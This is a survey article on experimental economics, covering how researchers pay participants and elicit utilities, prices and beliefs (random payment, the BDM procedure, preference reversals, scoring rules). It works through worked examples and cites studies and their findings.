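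Harrison and Swarthout object to this defense because researchers who pay for one random question rely on a form of independence, then use the answers to argue that people violate independence. In their view, "isolation" is usually another name for the independence axiom. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy reply that the practice is consistent as long as people don't reduce compound lotteries, and that most of the evidence suggests they don't.

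Some of that evidence comes from an experiment by Yoram Halevy in 2007. He asked people to value $2 bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn held five red and five black balls, and in two others an earlier random draw had decided the mix. Each urn gave a 50% overall chance of winning, so anyone who reduces compound lotteries should value the three bets equally. According to Healy's table, only 17% of people did. However, Halevy used the BDM procedure and paid for every valuation, so the payments may have affected the valuations people gave.

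### Bets with unknown odds

A similar problem arises when people dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown mix. In one question, a respondent chooses whether to bet $5 on red or on green. She prefers red because she knows its chance is one in three. In another question, she bets $5 on blue because the only alternative is a few cents. A coin toss decides which bet counts.

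If she bets on red and blue, her chance of winning could be anything from one in six to one in two, depending on the number of blue balls. If she bets on green and blue, her chance is exactly one in three, because two-thirds of the balls are green or blue and, whichever colour is drawn, the coin has a half chance of picking the matching bet. She can therefore avoid the ambiguity by choosing green, although she would choose red if that were the only question. The researcher would wrongly conclude from her choice of green that unknown odds don't bother her, even though she made it to avoid them.

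This assumes that she thinks of the coin toss as choosing the question after the ball is drawn. If she thinks of it as choosing the question before the draw, each bet remains just as ambiguous and she should stay with red. Aurélien Baillon, Halevy and Chen Li therefore suggest choosing the question before people answer. In an experiment published in 2022, they estimated that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their answers into a single problem and the other half treated each answer in isolation.

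### Testing random payment on real people

Healy recommends testing random payment by showing two groups the same set of questions. The researcher tells one group in advance which question will count and draws a question at random for the other. A simpler test would show the first group only the question that counts, but a difference between the groups' answers could then have two causes. The random payment may have failed, or the other questions may have changed what people wanted, for instance by making one option look better in comparison.

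Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden made such a comparison in 1991 for two choices between gambles. They pooled two groups who saw different questions and reported p-values of 0.223 and 0.052. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the payment scheme had no effect.) When Azrieli, Chambers and Healy separated the groups, they got 0.356 and 0.043, so the first choice gave no sign of an effect and the second gave weak evidence of one. Starmer and Sugden tested the scheme again with Robin Cubitt in 1998. The results were again mostly favourable, but in the first two of these experiments the groups didn't see the same questions.

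Harrison and Swarthout ran a larger test with 348 students at Georgia State University. Some students made a single choice between two gambles and were certain to be paid the result. Others made 30 choices and were paid the result of one picked at random, and some of these also expected another paid task afterwards. The prizes ranged from $5 to $70. Because no student did both versions, Harrison and Swarthout compared the groups by estimating the preferences that best explained their choices, allowing for differences in sex, ethnicity, year of study and grades.

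In the analysis that assumed expected utility, the payment scheme made no detectable difference (p = 0.70). In the analysis that allowed people to distort probabilities, as in the pessimist's example above, the scheme changed the estimated distortion (p = 0.045). Holt's objection predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The second p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and students with 30 questions saw many gambles that the others didn't, which alone could have made their choices differ.

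James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and Ulrich Schmidt compared eight payment schemes in 2015, including a single paid task, payment for every task and several versions of random payment. They found that the scheme significantly affected people's choices, and that random payment was not the only scheme with an effect. Both groups saw the same questions in only one of their comparisons between random payment and a single paid task.

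Drichoutis and colleagues repeated several of these treatments online, as part of three experiments with more than 3,800 participants in total. The payment scheme made no difference when one option was a sure amount. When both options were risky, people paid for every choice chose more cautiously. This is the opposite of the example of the ten coin tosses, where a cautious person takes more risks because they average out.

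The layout of choices can matter as much as payment. In 2019, David Freeman, Halevy and Terri Kneeland found that online workers chose a gamble over a sure sum more often when the choice was one row of a list than when it stood alone. They suggested that random payment could explain this if people don't follow expected utility. But Freeman and Guy Mayraz found a similar effect that year without a random draw, when they told people in advance which row would count, as Drichoutis and colleagues report. The list itself must therefore have influenced people.

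Alexander Brown and Healy found in 2018 that random payment could fail when all the choices appeared together in a list, but that it worked better when each choice appeared on its own screen, in random order. Healy still recommends random payment, with the questions kept as separate as possible and a physical device, such as a die, used for each random draw.

Some people may violate monotonicity for reasons that have nothing to do with how clearly the screens present the choices. Suppose a mother answers two questions about which of her children should get a treat, and one answer will be picked at random to count. She slightly prefers to give it to her daughter in either case, but she names her daughter once and her son once so that each has an equal chance. A researcher who assumes monotonicity would mistake her fairness for inconsistency.

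### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Random payment also requires that people can't change the list of questions. Adaptive questionnaires violate this requirement because they save time by basing each question on earlier answers.

When one answer is paid at random, a respondent can gain by lying if her answers determine what she is offered later. Suppose a gamble is worth $40 to her. The first question offers her the gamble or $50. If she takes the $50, the second question offers the gamble or $25, and if she takes the gamble, it offers the gamble or $75. The researcher will pay for one of the two answers at random. If she answers truthfully, she takes the $50 and then the gamble, for an average value of $45. If she falsely chooses the gamble first, she can then take the $75, for an average of $57.50.

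Random payment can fail to reward truthful answers even in a simple ranking task. Healy considers a researcher who asks someone for her favourite of three items, removes it, then asks for her favourite of the remaining two. If both questions are equally likely to count, she gets the same gamble whether she names her top two items in the true order or reversed. If the second question is more likely to count, she should name her second choice first and her favourite second.

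A person may also answer untruthfully to learn something. In one of Healy's examples, a player chooses twice between splitting $10 evenly and offering the other player only $1, which he can reject. She may prefer the even split but offer $1 first to find out whether he accepts. The experimenter can remove this incentive by asking him in advance whether he would accept $1 and telling her his answer whichever offer she makes.

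The researcher can solve the problem with the questions in a similar way, by fixing the full list in advance, asking only some of the questions, and using the answers to work out what the respondent would have chosen in the rest. In the first example, the list might compare the gamble with every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $100. The researcher draws one of these amounts at random, and the respondent gets whichever option her answers imply she prefers. If she pretends to prefer the gamble to $50 and the draw is $45, she gets a gamble worth $40 to her instead of $45. Her answers no longer affect which amounts she might be offered, so she has no reason to lie.

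An adaptive scheme can also avoid the random draw. Drichoutis and colleagues describe a method, published by Li in 2021, in which the option a person chooses in one question carries over to the next. She receives only what she chooses in the last question. If she always keeps the option she prefers, she ends up with her favourite of everything on offer, whereas an option she gives up may never return. There is no gamble over questions, so Holt's objection doesn't apply. But Azrieli, Chambers and Healy suspect that such schemes are complicated enough to confuse people.

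In 2021, Cathleen Johnson and her co-authors proposed a method called PRINCE, short for "prior incentive". Before the first question, the participant draws a sealed envelope that contains one real choice, such as a choice between the gamble and $45. The researcher then asks which option she would want for various choices the envelope might contain, and she answers as if giving instructions. At the end, they open the envelope and the researcher carries out her instructions for the choice inside.

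Nothing the participant says can change what is in the envelope, so the researcher can adapt the questions freely. The participant can also see this more easily than she could follow a proof. But she doesn't know what the envelope contains while she answers, so she still faces a gamble over the possible choices. If she multiplies out the probabilities, Holt's objection applies to the envelope too.

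## Can utilities be recovered when the options are gambles?

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak asked about wagers because people's preferences over gambles reveal the gaps between their utilities as well as the order. Suppose a woman ranks tea over coffee over water, and likes getting coffee for sure exactly as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water. If tea has a utility of 1 and water 0, coffee must have a utility of 0.6, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, including independence, has utilities that a researcher could work out this way.

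### Pricing a gamble

When the prizes are sums of money, researchers often ask for a certainty equivalent instead. Suppose a respondent owns a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. She states her selling price under the BDM procedure, with offers from $0 to $100. If her truthful price is $40, then $40 has half the utility of $100, counting the utility of $0 as zero. Her truthful price for a toss between $40 and $100 would then have three-quarters of the utility of $100. With enough such prices, the researcher could plot her whole utility curve.

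The random offer creates a difficulty because it is itself a gamble. If she states $40, she has a 40% chance of getting an offer below her price and playing the toss, and a 60% chance of selling for a random sum between $40 and $100. If she reduces compound lotteries, she treats this as a single gamble: a 20% chance of nothing, a 20% chance of $100 from the toss, and a 60% chance of a sum between $40 and $100. Each price gives a different gamble, and she states the price whose gamble she likes best. That price is her true certainty equivalent if her preferences satisfy independence, but it may not be otherwise.

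Suppose she is a pessimist who weights each extra dollar by the square of her chance of getting it, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. The toss is then worth $25 to her. Stating $25 makes the whole procedure worth about $41.40 to her, but stating $38.20 makes it worth about $42.40, the maximum. The researcher would therefore record her certainty equivalent as about $38 instead of $25.

Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that this problem is general. The design many experimenters had used elicits people's certainty equivalents if and only if their preferences fit expected utility theory. Choosing the offers differently would not fix this, and they showed that a wider class of experiments has a similar problem.

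Healy points out that the proof, like Holt's objection, assumes that people reduce compound lotteries. If the pessimist first replaces the toss with the $25 it is worth to her and then thinks about the offers, her best price is $25. But a researcher who wants to use these prices to test expected utility theory still needs a reason to believe them.

The same pessimist can also appear to contradict herself, even though her preferences are consistent. A 90% chance of $35 is worth $28.35 to her, so she would choose it over the toss. But her best price for it is about $31, compared with $38 for the toss, so she puts a higher price on the gamble she would turn down.

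### People who choose one bet and price the other higher

Psychologists had found this pattern in real people 16 years earlier, and it became known as preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately.

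In the first experiment, 173 students imagined selling the bets, and no one played for money. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them then priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Students rarely chose the riskier bet and priced the safer one higher. In the second experiment, students imagined buying the bets. In the third, 14 students played the bets for real money. They stated BDM selling prices after long individual instruction and gave every answer three times, with a chance to reconsider.

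| Experiment | Reversals among choices of the safer bet | Reversals among choices of the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary sales, 173 students | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary purchases, 66 students | 51% | 27% |
| Real sales, 14 students | 56% | 11% |

Afterwards, the experimenters told 11 of the 14 students that their answers were inconsistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter showed how he could exploit them. He would sell them the riskier bet at the high price they had named, swap it for the safer bet they preferred, buy that back at the low price they had named, and start again. Two refused to change any answers, insisting that these reflected how they felt. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that the reversals also appeared when they later repeated the work with gamblers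 in a Las Vegas casino.

Economists were suspicious, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) openly set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They used similar bets, such as a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 against an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and compared people who earned a flat fee with people whose answers determined their pay. The first group reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet, and the second group reversed 70%. If the reversals came from carelessness, real incentives should have reduced them.

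### The payment scheme as a cause

Preference reversals may be a product of the experiment rather than evidence of inconsistent preferences. Grether and Plott drew one answer at random for payment, so Holt's objection applied to their experiment. They also used the BDM procedure, so Karni and Safra's objection applied too. Uzi Segal added in 1988 that reversals could arise even in people who satisfy independence, if they don't reduce compound lotteries. Such a person might, for instance, think first about whether she will sell and only afterwards about the price.

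Lichtenstein and Slovic's own experiments limit how much this can explain. The students who were playing for real money played every bet they had chosen and every bet they had priced, so a random draw to decide which questions counted could not have distorted their answers. The 173 students in the first experiment had nothing at stake and faced no draw of any kind, and they reversed most often.

In a 1990 study, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman removed the BDM procedure but kept real payment. They picked a pair of bets at random and gave the participant either the bet she had chosen or the bet she had priced higher. Only the order of her prices mattered, so she couldn't gain by shading a price up or down as the pessimist does. People still reversed their preferences at about the usual rate. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* also concludes from later experiments that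 the evidence went against Holt's and Karni and Safra's explanations. Their argument about what BDM prices can reveal still stands, because they proved that the method can fail, whether or not that failure causes preference reversals.

### Pricing as a cause

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. A 99% chance of $4 needs only a small adjustment, so an error in it hardly matters, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a large one, so adjusting too little matters more. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

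The second experiment, which had 49 pairs of bets, supports this. People were more likely to price the riskier bet higher when its prize exceeded the safer bet's by more (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose. Possible losses affected the choices but not the prices. One student who had priced a bet at less than half its prize admitted that he had forgotten to consider that his chance of winning was much lower than a half.

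A habit of bargaining may have contributed. In the imaginary sales, people asked on average $3.56 more than the expected value of the riskier bets, while in the imaginary purchases they offered 4 cents less. But the sellers priced the safer bets 7 cents below their expected value. Someone holding out for more would probably have raised the price of both kinds of bet, although there is little room to raise the price of a nearly certain $4.

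Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to identify which answers produce a preference reversal. Suppose someone chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $7. She is then asked to choose between each bet and a sure $5. If she takes the $5 over the riskier bet, her price of $7 was too high. If she takes the safer bet over the $5, her price of $3 was too low. If she does neither, her choices are circular, because she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $5, and $5 to the safer bet. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had argued in 1983 that the fear of regret could produce such circles, but only about 10% of the reversals were circular. In about two-thirds, the only error was overpricing the riskier bet.

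Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give a different reason for the overpricing. A 99% chance of $4 is so similar to a sure $4 that people can easily compare it with sums of money. A 10% chance of $40 is harder to compare because they have to trade a bigger prize against worse odds. When people are unsure of their answer, they state prices closer to the middle of the range. If the 10% bet is worth $4 to someone and the prices run from $0 to $40, moving a fifth of the way to the middle would lead her to state $7.20.

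This explanation predicts that the reversals should disappear if people instead value each bet by stating what chance of winning a fixed prize would be as good as the bet. The riskier bet should then no longer be the harder one to value. Shubatt and Yang found that the reversals did disappear on average. With delayed payments, people likewise chose one payment but priced the other higher, and these reversals also disappeared on average when people valued both payments in units of time.

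However, valuing bets in probabilities is also biased. When people stated certainty equivalents, they seemed to give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. When they stated probabilities, they seemed to do the opposite. Researchers would therefore estimate conflicting utilities for the same people depending on which set of answers they used.

### Random errors

People also make random mistakes that favour neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether such mistakes alone could explain their results, assuming that everyone made them at the same rates. In the first experiment, people priced the safer bet higher only 12% of the time. Random mistakes pull a split towards 50–50, so if they were the only cause, people could truly have preferred the safer bet at most 12% of the time. But they chose it 51% of the time, which would mean that they chose wrongly more often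 than if they had tossed a coin. They didn't seem indifferent between the bets either. On a scale from 1 (slight preference) to 4 (very strong preference), people who chose the safer bet rated their preference 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

Smaller gaps could come from errors, though, if people price less accurately than they choose. Suppose 80% of people prefer the safer of two bets, and everyone, whichever bet they prefer, chooses the wrong one 5% of the time and prices the wrong one higher 30% of the time. Then 77% choose the safer bet but only 62% price it higher. People look more cautious when they choose, although their preferences are stable and neither task is biased.

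O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, used this idea to re-examine 323 earlier experiments. As usual, in most of them people were more cautious when making choices than when giving prices or other valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues then worked out which combinations of results stable preferences could produce if people differ from one another and their answers contain unbiased noise. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 45% of the experiments fell outside that range, and only 20% fell far enough outside it to rule out chance.

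That is weak evidence that preferences are stable, because the range covers half of all possible results. A sharper test needs choices and valuations from the same people. O'Donoghue and colleagues had such data from 424 other experiments. They sorted the experiments into 84 groups and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups. People were more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and when valuing in the other half. When the options were a sure sum and a gamble, people tended to be more cautious in choosing if the gamble had two possible outcomes, and in valuing if it had three.

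The sharper test also assumes that tastes and errors follow a normal distribution, so a rejection could mean that this assumption is wrong. Even so, the re-analysis undermines the general claim that people are more cautious when they choose than when they price. It is compatible with Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals, which came from bets they had designed to produce them. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the way people have to respond and randomness in their choices, which together fit the evidence better than either cause alone.

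### Asking for all the utilities at once

A researcher could ask for utilities directly instead of going through a long series of prices. *Responsive Lotteries*, by Feige and Tennenholtz, describes a scheme in which a person reports a utility for each of several options and then receives exactly one of them through a lottery whose odds are set by her report. If the odds respond to the report in the right way, she does best only by reporting her true utilities.

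If the researcher always gives a respondent the option she rates highest, she has no reason to lie about her favourite, but also no reason to rate the others carefully. To learn how much she likes her second choice, the researcher has to sometimes give it to her.

Take three prizes of $100, $40 and nothing, with utilities of 1, u and 0. She reports a number r for the $40, and the researcher gives her

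- the $40 with probability r,
- the $100 with probability (1 − r²)/2,
- nothing with probability (1 − r)²/2.

These add up to 1, and her expected utility is ur + (1 − r²)/2. Raising r slightly gains her u and costs her r, so she should raise it as long as r is below u and stop when they are equal. If u is 0.6, the results are as follows:

| Report | Chance of $40 | Chance of $100 | Chance of nothing | Expected utility |
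|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.660 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.680 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.675 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.600 |

The rule is equivalent to a BDM procedure with probabilities in place of prices. The researcher could produce the same odds by drawing a number t uniformly between 0 and 1. If t is below the respondent's report, she gets the $40. Otherwise, she gets a gamble that pays $100 with probability t. As in the ordinary procedure, small errors reduce her expected utility only slightly. If her true utility for the $40 is 0.6, reporting 0.5 loses her 0.005, on a scale where the gap between $100 and nothing is 1.

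This version works because everyone prefers $100 to $40 and $40 to nothing. If the options were a window seat, an aisle seat and a middle seat, the researcher wouldn't know the ranking. A passenger who wanted the window could call it her second choice, report 1 for it and get it for certain. Feige and Tennenholtz's quadratic rule prevents this. It gives the reported favourite with probability (4 − r²)/6, the second choice with probability (1 + 2r)/6 and the last with probability (1 − r)²/6. This is the same as using the simple rule a third of the time, giving her the reported favourite half the time and the second choice the remaining sixth. The favourite is now never less likely than the second choice, so she can't gain by swapping them. If u is 0.6, she gets her favourite about 61% of the time and her last choice less than 3% of the time.

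The drawback of this protection is that an error now hurts her only a third as much as before. The researcher could also give her the favourite more often, but that would weaken her incentive to report the other utilities accurately. For more than three options, the researcher can draw three at random and apply the rule to those. Feige and Tennenholtz think about four options is a practical number and suggest letting people move sliders while a pie chart shows how their odds change.

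None of this works for people who violate independence. The pessimist who squares every probability likes $40 as much as about a 63% chance of $100, but if she reduces the lottery to a single set of odds, her best report under the simple rule is about 0.74. Feige and Tennenholtz limit their claims to people with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. They did not test their claims on real respondents, who would have to recognize that the truthful report is best and care about differences of half a percent.

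### Comparing one person with another

Even a perfect scheme would recover each person's utilities only on that person's own scale. The researcher chose to call the best prize 1 and the worst 0, but 100 and 0, or 12 and 2, would describe the person equally well. Adding a constant to all her utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which gamble she prefers or which report is best for her.

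Suppose two passengers each truthfully rate the window seat 1, the middle seat 0.6 and the aisle seat 0. One mildly enjoys the view. The other is frightened of flying and calms down only when she can see out. An airline with one window seat left couldn't tell from these ratings who needed it more. Asking more questions about gambles over the three seats wouldn't help, because both passengers would make the same choices.

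Adding money to the options gives the airline a common unit. Feige and Tennenholtz suggest something similar for a company that wants to give its staff gift certificates from one of two shops. The company asks a sample of employees to rate both certificates alongside $50 and $100 in cash. It can then see, for example, that one employee values a certificate at $80 and another at $60. But if the second employee is much poorer, $60 may mean more to her than $80 means to the first. To judge who would benefit more, the company has to decide how to compare the value of a dollar to different people, which can't be determined from lotteries.

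## Do respondents understand that truth pays?

The pessimist who overpriced her coin toss understood the rules and still gave the researcher a misleading answer. Other respondents give misleading answers because they don't see how their answers determine what they get. A researcher can't easily tell these cases apart with an ordinary good, because she doesn't know what the good is worth to them. Economists therefore test procedures with a good whose value they set themselves, such as a card they will exchange for a fixed sum of money.

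### A card worth $2

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave each of 245 students a card worth $2 and used the BDM procedure to ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it. Each student wrote down a price, then uncovered a random offer on the back of the card. The offers started at $0, and the highest possible offer ranged from $4 to $8. Students who didn't sell their cards exchanged them for $2.

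Anyone who prefers more money to less should ask for $2. Only 41 of the students (16.7%) came within five cents of that. When they tried again after seeing how the first round had turned out, 31% did.

Most of the errors were systematic. Students tended to ask for too much, and they asked for more when the highest possible offer was higher. Cason and Plott concluded that some students had mistaken the procedure for a first-price auction, in which people trade at the price they name. Some students also said they should receive the price they had written down.

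A student who believes this has reason to ask for more than $2. If offers go up to T and she asks for b, she thinks she will gain b − 2 whenever the offer is at least b, which happens with probability (T − b)/T. Her expected gain, (b − 2)(T − b)/T, is largest when b is halfway between 2 and T. So she should ask for $3 if offers go up to $4 and $5 if they go up to $8. Her price depends on the range of offers even though the card is worth exactly $2 to her and she has no reference point or fear of loss.

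The same mistake could explain why people who own ordinary goods usually ask much more for them than other people would pay. Many economists take this gap as evidence that giving something up feels like a loss. Suppose, for example, that a mug is worth $5 to everyone and prices run from $0 to $10. Sellers who expect to receive their own price should ask for $7.50, and buyers who expect to pay their own price should offer $2.50. The researcher would wrongly think that sellers value the mug three times as highly as buyers do. Cason and Plott conclude that researchers should not simply infer preferences from choices, because a mistake about the rules can look like an unusual preference.

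### Other ways to get the price wrong

If people mistake the BDM procedure for a first-price auction, they should do well in a real first-price auction. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. They repeated the original experiment with similar results, though even fewer of their participants (7.9%) stated the correct value, and then compared behaviour across four treatments. Participants who saw the BDM task and a first-price task side by side treated the two as the same, despite a warning that the rules differed. But the misconception that fitted the BDM answers could not also explain what people did in the related tasks, so at least some participants must have been confused in another way.

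Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, tested for the misconception by making it harder for students to think. They recruited 269 students in Athens to sell a card worth €5, with random offers up to €8. Half sold it under the BDM rules. The other half received their own price if they sold, so their best price was €6.50. Just before naming a price, each student had four seconds to memorise either one letter or six, and could earn €8 for recalling them afterwards. If people tend to confuse a harder task with an easier one, those memorising six letters should have been more likely to treat the BDM task as a first-price auction.

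With six letters to remember, students priced the card less accurately under the BDM rules, but random choice explained their answers better than first-price reasoning did. Students who scored well on a test of abstract reasoning were largely unaffected. Under the first-price rules, the extra letters did little harm, and students with lower scores did about as well as the rest. This is surprising because the best first-price answer takes some calculation, while the best BDM answer was printed on the card.

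Random answers can also depend on the price range. Someone who picks any price from $0 to $6 with equal probability asks for $3 on average, which is too much for a $2 card. With a wider range, she will ask for more on average. To tell guessing from first-price reasoning, a researcher needs cards whose values lie in different parts of the range. Two later experiments used such cards.

In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (Späth, 2023), 150 people in Potsdam were asked to sell an object worth either 60 or 30 points, with offers up to 100. The instructions were short and contained no examples. Only 13.3% of those with the 60-point object named a best price, as did 5.3% of those with the 30-point object.

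Drichoutis and colleagues used cards worth $1 and $3 in the BDM part of their online experiments. Each of the 2,575 participants priced both cards with offers up to $4, $5 and $6, after reading several examples and answering comprehension questions. They named the exact value 15.5% of the time and came within 10% of it 31% of the time.

The table compares average prices in the two experiments with the averages that first-price reasoning and random guessing would each produce. For the second experiment, the average prices are estimates for people who knew they would be paid for one of their six answers.

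| Experiment | True value | Highest offer | Average price | First-price reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Späth | 60 points | 100 points | 73 | 80 | 50 |
| Späth | 30 points | 100 points | 54 | 65 | 50 |
| Drichoutis and colleagues | $1 | $4 | $1.48 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Drichoutis and colleagues | $1 | $6 | $1.90 | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| Drichoutis and colleagues | $3 | $4 | $2.71 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
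| Drichoutis and colleagues | $3 | $6 | $3.17 | $4.50 | $3.00 |

Neither mistake explains every row. Guessing would have pulled the average in the first row below 60, so many people there must have asked for more on purpose. The most common price was 80, which is the price that first-price reasoning leads to, although it is also a round number. First-price reasoning can't explain the result for the $3 card with offers up to $4, because it would have pushed the average above $3. Guessing, or a tendency to answer near the middle of the range, would have lowered it. Perhaps the examples and comprehension questions stopped some people from using first-price reasoning but left others unsure what to answer. The two experiments also differed in their participants and stakes, so this explanation is speculative.

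Drichoutis and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains their results, because they removed people who rushed or failed attention checks and corrected every wrong answer to the comprehension questions. But someone can correctly work out what she would receive at a given price without noticing that her true value is always her best answer.

Payment made no detectable difference either. The researchers varied the chance of payment from 100% down to 0.2%, told another group that its answers were hypothetical, and tried five ways of combining payments across questions. The average error was about 51% of the card's value when payment was certain and 55% when there was no payment. Errors cost only a few cents even when payment was certain, so this doesn't show that incentives never matter.

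Späth is more hopeful, concluding that the procedure can show which of two goods people value more highly, because people asked for more when the object was worth more. But a 30-point difference in value raised the average price by only 19 points, so a researcher who took the prices literally would underestimate the difference by more than a third and might miss a smaller one.

### A gap among people who understand

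Cason and Plott showed that confusion could make sellers' prices higher than buyers'. Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber asked whether the gap would disappear among people who weren't confused. In November 2014, they brought 140 students to a laboratory in Zurich and made about half of them buyers and the rest sellers. The students first traded a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs, using a list of prices from 0 to 20 francs, and then traded a box of chocolates in the same way.

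The list showed what each choice would pay. Before confirming their choices, students also had to enter the result they would get at each of the 21 prices, and they earned an extra 2 francs for getting them all right the first time. About 70% of students priced the card correctly. Buyers valued it at 8.43 francs on average and sellers at 9.01, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the chocolates, buyers would pay 4.78 francs on average, while sellers wanted 8.62.

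The researchers then kept only the students who priced the card correctly and entered every result correctly on their first attempt, for both the card and the chocolates. Sellers in this group still asked for much more than buyers would pay, so the gap does not require misconceptions, even if they can produce one.

The experiment doesn't show what causes the gap, and the three researchers don't claim that it is fear of loss. The card had its value printed on it, whereas students had to decide what the chocolates were worth. Even if they understood the rules, a seller might have started from the shop price of such a box, and a buyer from what she usually spends on sweets.

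### When explaining the incentives makes answers worse

A clear explanation doesn't always help. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied the binarized scoring rule, a popular way to reward people for reporting their beliefs. Participants knew the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, and they had to report that probability. If a participant reported q, she had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue.

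If the true probability of red is π, her overall chance of winning is

π[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − π)(1 − q²).

Raising q slightly changes this at a rate of 2(π − q), so she should raise q when it is below π and lower it when it is above. The truth is best for anyone who wants the highest chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk. If red has an 80% chance, her options include these:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance of $8 |
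|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

One group saw the two middle columns for each report they considered, and the researchers also told them that the truth would give them the best chance of winning. Another group saw no numbers about the incentives. Every participant knew the true probability, so the researchers could check each report. People who saw the numbers gave false reports much more often, and those reports tended to be too close to 50%. People who saw no numbers didn't show this bias, so they must have understood the question.

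The table suggests why the numbers did harm. If a participant lowers her report from 80% to 70%, her chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. This looks attractive unless she remembers that red is four times as likely. The lower report also protects her against the worse outcome and reduces her overall chance of winning by only one point, worth 8 cents. The temptation is even stronger when she is nearly certain. If red has a 99% chance, reporting 89% raises her chance of winning on blue from 2% to 21% and lowers her chance on red by about one point.

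Danz and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. The bias towards 50% disappeared, but false reports remained common, so trouble with combining the probabilities was only part of the cause. In another version, participants learned about the incentives gradually, from feedback after each round. At first they were as truthful as the group given no numbers, but by the end they gave false reports as often as the group given numbers.

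In the last version, the researchers dropped the question about beliefs. They showed people the available pairs of chances, told them how likely red was and asked which pair they wanted. The scoring rule relies on people wanting the pair that matches their true belief, which is the one with the highest overall chance of winning. Most people chose a different pair, and again they leaned towards the middle. They weren't misreporting, since nobody had asked them to report a belief.

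Danz and colleagues therefore propose that a procedure should be behaviourally as well as theoretically incentive compatible. They suggest two minimum tests, both of which the binarized scoring rule failed. Telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the rewards should pick the one that is best for them in theory.

Such failures can change a study's conclusions. Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund found in 2007 that men chose to compete in tournaments more often than women, partly because they were more overconfident. Danz and colleagues repeated that experiment twice, using the scoring rule to measure confidence, and men competed more both times. When participants saw no numbers about the incentives, men were again more overconfident, and this helped explain why they competed more. When participants saw the numbers, their reports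 bunched towards the middle and the difference in confidence disappeared. A researcher who had run only the version with the numbers would have concluded that confidence played no part in men's greater willingness to compete.

If people are most truthful when they can't see the incentives, the incentives may not be the reason they're truthful. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared the binarized scoring rule and a version of the BDM procedure for beliefs with asking people online without rewarding accuracy. The procedures with better theoretical properties didn't always produce better data. Asking without rewards may work less well when people have a reason to lie, which they don't when reporting the chance of a red urn.

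### Which truthful rules can people recognise?

Experimenters often try to avoid confusion by saying that telling the truth is in people's interest. But people may not believe this if they can't see why. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* notes that such announcements are common, but reports that the highest possible offer still influenced sellers' prices.

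Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) develops a theory of when people can recognise for themselves that a rule makes telling the truth their best strategy. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where a person could depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if everyone has such a strategy. People can then see that the truth is best by comparing two results, without considering each possible price separately.

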